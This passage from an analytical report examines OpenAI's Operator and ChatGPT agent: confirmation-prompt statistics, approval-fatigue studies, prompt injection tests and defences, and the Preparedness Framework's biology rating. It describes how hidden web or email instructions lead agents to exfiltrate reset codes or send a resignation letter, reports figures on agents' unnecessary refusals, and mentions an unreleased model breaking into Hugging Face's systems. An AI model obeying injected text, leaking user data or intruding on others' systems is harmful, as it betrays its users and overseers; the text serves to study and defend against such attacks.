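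OpenAI deliberately made Operator overcautious at first, so it turned down some legitimate requests. On the company's standard test for ChatGPT, the January model avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's addendum, the o3-based model that replaced it in May refused fewer legitimate requests in testing without becoming more permissive. Unnecessary refusals on agent tasks fell from 30% to 13%, while refusals of illicit activities and of prohibited financial activities both rose from 97% to 100%.

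### How often the agents asked and refused

Confirmation recall is the share of actions requiring confirmation that the agent asks the user to confirm. OpenAI first measured it in January, on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The July system card gives figures for all three models.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
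| Recall, changing permissions | – | – | 100.0% |
| Recall, high-stakes messages | – | – | 99.9% |
| Recall, financial transactions | – | – | 100.0% |
| Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The differences in overall recall are too small to be meaningful. On a test the size of January's, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about ±2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between any two models. Scores also vary with the version of the test. The two versions of Operator scored 92% and 94% in OpenAI's May addendum, but 90.8% and 92.1% in the July card. The safest reading is that the agents became neither more nor less reliable at asking the user over six months.

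If an agent performs ten actions that each require a prompt, and it asks with a probability of 0.91 each time, independently of the other cases, the chance that it asks all ten times is 0.91^10, or about 39%. In the other 61% of such runs, it takes at least one action without asking. On average, it skips 0.9 prompts in every ten.

The true figure is probably higher than 91.0%. OpenAI calls it an underestimate because a large fraction of the apparent failures were false negatives, where the test recorded a failure that hadn't happened. OpenAI doesn't say how large the fraction was. If it was half, recall would be 95.5% and the chance of getting all ten prompts would rise to about 63%.

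Treating each failure to ask as independent is also a simplification. An agent that fails to ask about one calendar entry may well fail to ask about the next, because the situation is nearly the same. More runs would then have no failures, but in the bad runs the agent would change a whole batch of entries without asking.

ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation much more reliably before critical actions. At a rate of 99.9% for high-stakes messages, the chance that it asks before every one of ten such messages is about 99%. OpenAI found no failures for payments or permission changes. The prompts it skips are therefore overwhelmingly for less serious actions, and a user who mainly fears an unapproved purchase has little reason to worry about skipped prompts.

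A perfect score is hard to interpret without a sample size, though, and the card gives none. If a test finds no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The test for messages must have used at least several hundred trials, because a score of 99.9% isn't possible with fewer.

The critical categories cover permissions, high-stakes messages and financial transactions, but they also leave out some errors that users would mind. Of the five serious errors in January, the food order is clearly a transaction, and the misdirected email might count as a high-stakes message. The two bulk removals of email labels and the wrongly dated medication reminder fit none of the three categories, so only OpenAI's overall score applies to them. If that score included critical actions, recall on ordinary ones must have been somewhat below 91%.

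Neither measure covers unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall and would be nearly useless.

The refusal scores are more troubling. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the version of Operator it replaced had refused 98%. The share let through rose from one in fifty to about one in nine. The card reports both figures but does not explain the drop. One possible cause is a trade-off between refusals and helpfulness, but the May model had improved on both.

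Even if the agent failed to refuse a transfer, it would still have to ask the user before completing it, and watch mode should be active on a bank's website. In related tests, ChatGPT agent refused 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling and 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy, and it passed all eight manual tests of whether it would mistakenly share sensitive data. But when the agent doesn't refuse, the remaining protection depends on the user, who has just asked for the transfer and is likely to approve it.

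### Do people who are asked often still read the question?

OpenAI's tests show how often the agent checked with the user. The usefulness of those checks depends on how well the user responds, and most of the evidence on that comes from other products.

The largest body of data concerns Claude Code, a coding agent made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and defines approval fatigue as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

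A high acceptance rate may mean that users are fatigued or that most commands are harmless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would accept 97% of them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to know which prompts users should reject.

Anthropic ran an experiment on permission prompts through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated reviewer called "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands.

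This is the strongest evidence that prompts can fail almost completely, but it may overstate the problem for Operator. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake. Anthropic published the result while announcing that it would stop prompting most users by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works poorly. The testers who got through fifty prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the decline over a session.

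Self-reports are consistent with this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because their trust has grown. That is a reason to be cautious about designing agents that learn from past approvals what they may do without asking.

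The approval prompts are partly at fault. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, while more informative formats, such as a preview of the changes, appear with less common kinds of request. Operator, by contrast, asked in plain English with the page in view.

ChatGPT agent also asked for approval less often than coding agents do. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. A Plus subscriber to ChatGPT agent had 40 messages a month. If each task ended in one or two prompts, that subscriber would see 40 to 80 a month, which a developer could exceed in an afternoon. The message cap presumably had more to do with computing costs than with safety, but it would still have limited fatigue. Pro subscribers, with 400 messages a month, were closer to the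 developers' situation.

Results were more favourable for everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action.

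That group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They were clearly reading, since people who clicked at random or always said yes would have treated both kinds alike. They also distinguished between degrees of intrusion. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but does little harm. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The decisions took an average of 142 seconds per person, or about eight seconds each.

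The session was too short to test fatigue over weeks, and it involved no real money or data. But even fresh and willing participants let 40% of the excessive actions go ahead. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In another group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and left only ten for participants to decide, including all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than those who decided on all 18 actions. The result might be different over a longer period, but it counts against the idea that each unnecessary prompt uses up part of a fixed supply of attention.

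A prompt stops an error only if the agent asks and the user notices, so multiplying recall by the share of errors users notice gives a rough figure for how many errors prompts would stop. With recall at 91%, that figure is about 54% for users as attentive as Yan's and about 12% for users like Anthropic's testers. Perfect recall would raise these figures only to 60% and 14%. The settings differ too much to treat any of these numbers as an estimate for Operator, but they suggest that the user's attention matters far more than the last few points of recall.

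They also cast doubt on OpenAI's claim in its January card that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%. The card does not explain how OpenAI arrived at this figure. With recall at 92%, a 90% reduction would require users to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked about, far more than in any study of real users.

### The case for asking anyway

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review covering five commercial agents, concludes that relying on users to enforce permissions creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. It also notes that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over. Anyone arguing against permission prompts therefore has to show that the alternative is better for the action in question.

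Automated review is probably better than constant user approval for routine commands in a coding session. Willison accepts this in his comments on Anthropic's August figures, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that the tool is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

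That kind of mistake is the best argument for checking with the user. Whether deleting a branch of code or buying travel insurance is an error depends on what the user wants, and often nobody else knows. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their participants' idea of a correct result was subjective and changed as the task went on. One participant noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. A better model would make fewer mistakes reading a page, but it would still need information about what its user prefers.

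People also seem to want to be asked. In a third group in Yan's study, 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could tell the assistant to always go ahead, never go ahead, or ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This did not protect them especially well, because they approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. They may have felt that they had already taken a precaution by choosing to be asked.

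How people respond depends a good deal on what the agent asks them to approve. The same Claude Code users who rejected 3% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must have been about taste or technical approach rather than danger, but they show that the users had read the plans. Operator's prompts are arguably closer to a plan than to a shell command, because they came once, at the end of a task, and concerned something the user could recognise.

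Plans also have the advantage of coming before the agent has done anything. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. The agent took fewer problematic actions when people worked from a plan, but the same people were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was on the screen. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether the risky moment seemed to call for judgment.

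By this standard OpenAI chose reasonable moments for its prompts, since most people recognise paying and sending as important steps. The weakness is that the agent makes the earlier choices on its own, such as the product, the date and the recipient, and the user sees them only as details of a nearly finished task. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy for Operator to fill in their address, but wanted it to stop and offer them a few products to choose from.

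Confirmation prompts also help against attacks, even when the user isn't very attentive. They interrupt an attack that depends on the agent acting immediately, and users are more likely to notice a request to approve an email they never asked for than a wrong date in one they did ask for.

Only OpenAI could have measured how much the prompts achieved in Operator itself. By July 2025 it had six months of use to draw on, including whatever users had approved, declined or corrected. In the July card, OpenAI says it might revisit watch mode in light of "what we learn from deployment", but the card's figures on confirmations all come from tests of the model and do not include how often Operator users said no when asked.

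## How well did the agents resist instructions hidden in web pages?

By the time the agent asks the user for confirmation, it may have followed an attacker's instructions for several steps. OpenAI therefore also tried to make the model recognise and ignore such instructions, which is difficult because of how language models process text.

### Why an agent obeys a stranger

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text or images. Operator's sequence contained OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and screenshots of the open page. Developers can label these parts, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research on training models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But the labels are part of the same input, and although the model has learned to give them weight, a cleverly worded page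 may still influence it more.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and vulnerable because they do so no matter who wrote them.

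In OpenAI's restaurant example, the user asks the agent to find a restaurant, and an attacker uses a web comment to ask it to send a password reset code from Gmail to another site. Once the agent reads the comment, both requests are in its input. The user has already allowed the agent to look at email, so opening the inbox seems a normal part of the job, and the model may treat the attacker's request as one more step. The attack needs no software bug, because the agent is supposed to read email and open websites.

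Such thefts require what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Here the inbox holds the private data, the comment is the untrusted content, and the attacker's site receives the data. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from doing many of the tasks people want it for.

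An injection can also do harm without stealing anything. In another of OpenAI's examples, text in an apartment listing tricks the agent into recommending that apartment whatever the user asked for. The user gets a plausible answer and has little reason to suspect it. In July 2025 OpenAI warned that attackers could put instructions in a page's metadata or invisible elements, where someone watching the browser would not see them.

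### The layers around the model

OpenAI launched Operator with several defences against hidden instructions. It trained the model to ignore them, and reported that the model recognised all but one case from an early internal red-teaming session. A second model, the monitor, checked the screen and paused the agent if it found suspicious content. OpenAI also used automated and human review to look for suspicious patterns of access, and could add what it found to the monitor within hours.

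The standing instructions contained a blunter rule, which was to ignore any instructions on the screen and to check with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. Taken literally, the first part would make shopping impossible, since "enter your postcode to see delivery times" is also an instruction. The model had to judge which instructions belonged to the task, and attackers try to manipulate that judgment.

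The monitor had the same difficulty. Willison (2025) reproduces a screenshot that Miles Brundage shared a few days after the launch. It shows Operator paused on a meme generator, apparently because the monitor had reacted to the caption the user had typed, "I can assist with any user request". Operator offered a button to mark the text as safe and resume. The user could dismiss this false alarm with one click, but people who see many false alarms learn to press the button out of habit.

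OpenAI kept these kinds of defence for ChatGPT agent, along with confirmation prompts and watch mode. It also limited the terminal's network access and switched off memory. These two restrictions did not depend on a model's judgment, so they worked no matter how persuasive the malicious text was. They did not cover the visual browser, which had to open unfamiliar pages and fill in forms to be useful.

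Several cybersecurity organisations attacked ChatGPT agent before its release, while OpenAI's own staff concentrated on injections that could steal data. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. This is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but a weaker one for not publishing how often they succeeded against all the layers of defence together.

### What the tests measured

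OpenAI published results for the model alone. Three tests in the visual browser measured the share of cases in which the model resisted, covering ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

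In the first row, the failure rate fell from 18% to 11% and then to 5% on scenarios that red teamers had identified. OpenAI reports a better score, 99.5%, for ChatGPT agent's text browser, but it generated those test cases synthetically, so the gap between the two browsers may only reflect an easier test.

The other two tests concern data theft. In one, the attacker wants information the agent already has, such as an address the user mentioned earlier. In the other, the agent would have to retrieve the data first. The restaurant attack is an example of the second kind, because the agent has to look in the inbox for the reset code. All three models did worse on the second test, even though the extra steps gave them more chances to detect the attack.

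ChatGPT agent also scored lower on both data-theft tests than the version of Operator it replaced. It failed 33% of the time when it would have to fetch the data, compared with 25% for Operator on o3. OpenAI published the figures side by side without commenting on the decline.

The decline may be due to chance, which we can't rule out because OpenAI does not give the number of cases. Scores of 58%, 75% and 67% could come from as few as twelve cases, with the models passing seven, nine and eight. In a set that small, the drop from 75% to 67% is a single case. A drop of this size would need roughly 250 separate cases for each model to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the two-point drop on the other theft test would need more than 3,000.

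Even on the most favorable reading, the figures provide no evidence that ChatGPT agent protected private data better than the last version of Operator. OpenAI was about to offer ChatGPT agent to far more people, with connectors that could give it access to more of their data.

The tests leave out the monitors, confirmation prompts and network limits, so they overstate the danger to a user of the whole product. If a monitor caught nine out of ten attacks that had fooled the model, the failure rate on data the agent would have to fetch would drop from 33% to about 3%. This assumes the monitor does as well on these attacks as on any others, which is doubtful, since text that passes for ordinary page content can fool both the agent and the monitor. The nine-in-ten rate is hypothetical because the July card includes no score for the monitors.

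The percentages also don't measure the risk per task. Most web pages contain no attack, and most attacks are probably cruder than those professional red teamers devise. But a determined attacker is more dangerous than any fixed set of test cases, because he can keep rewriting the text until it works and then leave it where thousands of agents will read it. At a failure rate of 5%, a comment that reached a thousand unprotected agents would mislead about fifty of them. This is why Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security, where attackers actively look for gaps in a defence.

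Willison reported in February that an outside researcher had got past Operator's defences less than four weeks after its launch. On launch day, he had predicted that this would happen. He later listed the case with more than a dozen similar exploits of products from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and others, and noted that the companies had promptly fixed almost all of them. They usually blocked the route through which the data left, which meant that the model remained about as easy to mislead and other routes were still undiscovered.

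### From resisting attacks to limiting the damage

In Operator's system card, OpenAI described resistance to prompt injection as an open research problem and predicted that adversaries would invent new attacks. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, with an agent working inside the user's own browser, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

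Stuckey also said the long-term goal was for people to be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would their most security-aware colleague or friend. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, objected that software, unlike a friend, cannot be held to account for breaking that trust. He was also unconvinced by the promise of overlapping safeguards, because making an attack harder does not help if an attacker still gets through. He thought it unfair to leave users to decide which sites were safe enough for an agent logged in to their accounts.

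He also liked the "logged out mode", which let the agent work without access to the user's accounts and so removed much of the private data from the trifecta. The other measure he liked was OpenAI's investment in responding quickly to new attacks. Because OpenAI runs the service centrally, it can spot a new attack pattern among all its users and block it for everyone. This doesn't help the first victims, but it should stop a successful attack from working for long.

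In November OpenAI wrote of prompt injection that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", though it expected attackers to put serious effort into it. By then OpenAI's teams had spent thousands of hours on red teaming for prompt injection, and the company was paying outside researchers who could show a realistic way to expose user data.

The following month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explained how the company trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the agent would react. The attacker then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacks that work. OpenAI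 does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over external ones.

In one attack the system found, a malicious email sits in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its contents as instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

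OpenAI says the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent to resist these strategies, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI did not publish scores from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the new version resists attacks.

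The same post says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, noted that this admission raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. OpenAI responded by trying to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. That may well deter criminals who want easy money, but it offers less protection to a journalist or an executive whose inbox an attacker would work hard to reach.

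Early in 2026 OpenAI put more emphasis on what happens after an attack has succeeded. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) deals with one way to steal data without the user noticing. Websites normally record the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker who gets the agent to open an address containing the user's private data can read that data in the site's records. The agent may open the address in the background, for example by loading an image.

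To prevent this, OpenAI checks each exact address against an index of the public web, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent may open it automatically. For any other address, the agent has to look for another source or the user sees a warning. A list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, and it would trigger so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

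This is a clever solution to a narrow problem. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not protect against false information on the page or harmful instructions that involve no such link.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking security rules. Outside researchers told OpenAI about one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025, which used an email written to look like routine office business. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

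According to OpenAI, a filter that scans incoming text for malicious commands usually misses attacks like this, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company compares a better defence to how an employer manages a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and succeed, so the employer caps refunds to limit the loss from any one mistake.

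OpenAI looks for two things an attacker needs to exploit an agent, a way to influence it and an ability the attacker could misuse, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI says that most of the attempts to steal information that it knows of fail because the model refuses. For the rest, a safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when the agent is about to send out information from the conversation. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for approval.

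The change of emphasis brings OpenAI much closer to Willison's position. In June 2025, a month before ChatGPT agent launched, he quoted a research paper's principle that an agent that has read untrusted text must be unable to take consequential actions because of it. OpenAI's version is looser because it allows the action if the user agrees. This brings back all the weaknesses of confirmation prompts, though a warning that shows the data about to be sent is easier to judge than most.

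### Lockdown Mode and ChatGPT Work

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the network requests an attacker could use to steal data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that it disables live browsing, deep research and agent mode. It was available even to free users, though Bonifacic (2026) described it in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* as meant for the small number of people who might need it.

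Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving in the last stage of a theft. It does not keep malicious instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's help page, which warns that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still distort an answer.

Willison approved of the limits, mainly because they are fixed rules that don't rely on an AI model an attacker might fool. But he also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a sufficiently determined data thief. OpenAI's strongest protection against data theft works partly by switching the agent off.

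Fixed rules can also have gaps. In November 2026, researchers got past Lockdown Mode and OpenAI patched it, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Such a gap is still easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, because engineers can find and correct the faulty rule.

ChatGPT Work, which was open only to subscribers paying $20 a month or more, had looser default limits. Willison (2026) examined its cloud version in August in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. Code run in ChatGPT Work could connect to the internet, which code in an ordinary ChatGPT chat still could not do. Users could restrict it to a list of sites, but the default appeared to allow all sites. Willison contrasts this with Anthropic's equivalent, whose list of permitted sites was very short. ChatGPT Work also kept files between sessions, and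 a new session could reach all 171 folders that Willison counted from his earlier work.

His review is mostly enthusiastic. He calls open internet access by far the most exciting feature for him, and his complaints are about a confusing product and poor documentation. But by the logic of his own trifecta, the changes since July 2025 are significant. At that time, OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access and switched off memory to guard against prompt injection. A year later, code in ChatGPT Work could by default reach far more of the internet, and the agent could read files from unrelated tasks.

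OpenAI had said from the start that it might revisit both restrictions, and Safe Url or better training may have made them less necessary. But none of its posts on prompt injection between November 2025 and March 2026 includes a resistance score to compare with those from July 2025. Its standing page, *Understanding prompt injections*, describes training, monitoring, link checks and the other layers, but not how well they work.

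### Learning from release, or releasing a known flaw?

One argument in OpenAI's defence is that attackers study the released product and adapt to its defences, so a laboratory cannot fully predict what they will try. Outsiders broke Operator's defences while it was still a $200 preview. The email that worked half the time came from researchers testing a released product. OpenAI cites it in explaining why filtering text was not enough, and the finding led to a change in a safeguard.

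The timing also counts in OpenAI's favour. If few criminals were using prompt injection in late 2025, learning about it then risked less harm than learning about it after agents handled more money and private data. Email providers aren't expected to eliminate fraud before they offer accounts, and by OpenAI's assessment, holding back every agent until someone solves prompt injection could mean waiting forever.

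Critics can answer that OpenAI did not need a public release to discover the basic flaw. Willison had named it in 2022, and red teamers had carried out injections through ChatGPT plugins before the plugins launched in 2023. The principle of limiting what a misled agent can do had also been published before ChatGPT agent came out. OpenAI's most productive source of new attacks, the automated attacker, ran against a simulator and found strategies that neither users nor outside researchers had reported. OpenAI might have been able to build something like it before giving the agent access to people's inboxes, although the attacker depends on strong models and may have been less effective earlier.

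Iterative deployment is easier to defend for Operator than for ChatGPT agent. Releasing a small preview with an acknowledged weakness is a reasonable way to find out how people will attack it. By July 2025 OpenAI had already run that preview, and ChatGPT agent scored no better on data theft than the model it was replacing. OpenAI still widened access and added connectors to private accounts. Its restrictions on memory and the terminal show that it took the danger seriously, but attackers could still steal data through the browser.

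The comparison with email fraud is also limited because people have some experience of what a suspicious message looks like, whereas a user of ChatGPT agent might never see the comment that misled it. OpenAI's launch post told users to "weigh these tradeoffs" when deciding what information to give the agent, but users had no figure for how often attacks succeeded against the product as a whole.

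## Why was ChatGPT agent treated as High biological capability?

Besides prompt injection, which turns an agent against its own user, OpenAI had to plan for users who would deliberately use the agent to harm other people, for example by getting help with a biological weapon. OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework for dangers of this kind, and the framework's thresholds apply before release. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, though the company had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition.

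### How the framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force at the July launch, covers only very large harms, such as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI follows three "Tracked Categories" most closely: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A capability belongs on this list if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe, if nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

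Each category has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

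OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were instead updated for each new model, it would include OpenAI's own earlier releases, and no model would ever look like a large step.

The process begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, senior staff whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. For a High model, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards against misuse and judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

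The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

A High model needs safeguards before release, along with security controls against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so its rule was to halt further development until it had.

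### Two versions of the release rule

OpenAI released Operator under an older version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Two weeks after Operator's launch, OpenAI (2025) still listed the "medium" rule that Operator had met in an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI replaced the rule on 15 April, three months before it launched ChatGPT agent.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
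|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk at "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Check on the safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Assess each safeguard and how well it works |
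| Unsafe releases by rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on conditions |

ChatGPT agent might also have passed under the 2023 rule. That rule barred the release of a model still rated high after safeguards, but OpenAI could release a model that started out high if safeguards brought it down to medium. One worked example in the 2023 text follows a model through this process, from a high rating for persuasion to approval for release.

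OpenAI now has to produce different evidence that its safeguards work. In 2023 it planned to run the same capability tests with and without safeguards and compare the results. It now calls that approach flawed, with some justification. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, but that score is little help in predicting what happens when someone gets around the refusals. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately, for example by asking how much effort expert attackers need to defeat it.

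This method is better, but its standard is vaguer. Unlike "Medium", which had a written definition, "sufficiently minimize" has no number or level attached, so OpenAI's leadership has to decide in each case how much remaining risk is acceptable.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, makes a similar complaint. It calls the new version clearly better than the old one and more sensibly structured, but also "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the requirements as stronger. Both descriptions can be true, since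 the new version requires better evidence but doesn't say how much is enough.

The biology thresholds also became narrower. In 2023, a model also counted as high if it let an expert develop any novel threat, and as critical if it let people with no training create a known one. The 2025 version drops the rule about untrained people and covers experts only if the new threat is highly dangerous. But the rule that mattered for ChatGPT agent, about helping people with basic training, stayed much the same, so the designation doesn't seem to result from these changes.

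OpenAI also removed persuasion, the only risk it had rated "medium" for Operator, from the risks its framework tracks, arguing that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that persuasion partly calls for a society-wide response, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

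The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2023 version has no such clause.

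These are real conditions, but the last one is weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. Rivals can also affect a decision less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, and this doesn't require a public announcement.

The issue was relevant in July 2025. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, pointed out that xAI had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information. Testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but had not published the results. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its system card for ChatGPT agent.

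OpenAI is changing its Preparedness Framework again. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, called Astra, seemed close to Critical capability in cybersecurity.

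### Small steps towards a threshold

In the July system card, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT agent was only slightly more capable than earlier models, but that those models were "already on the cusp" of High. On this reasoning, recent gains that might each look minor could together carry a model across the threshold.

Suppose a test can detect only differences of five points or more, and each of four successive models improves by three points. No single comparison between a model and the one before would show a detectable change, but the last model would be twelve points better than the one OpenAI started from. A company that compared each model only with the one before could cross any threshold without noticing.

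The argument is sound, and it suits a threshold that OpenAI defines relative to the tools of 2021. But it doesn't show which model crosses that threshold. OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to designate o3 as High a few months earlier, or to wait for the next model. OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, but the system card doesn't state them for biology, so a reader can't tell how close the agent came to them.

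OpenAI also had more reason to worry about knowledge in biology than in any other category. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued that materials are less of a barrier to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on few people having the knowledge and laboratory skills. He said that without safeguards the agent "could narrow that knowledge gap" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). OpenAI had warned in June that its models might soon provide novice uplift, which means making an untrained person better at a harmful task.

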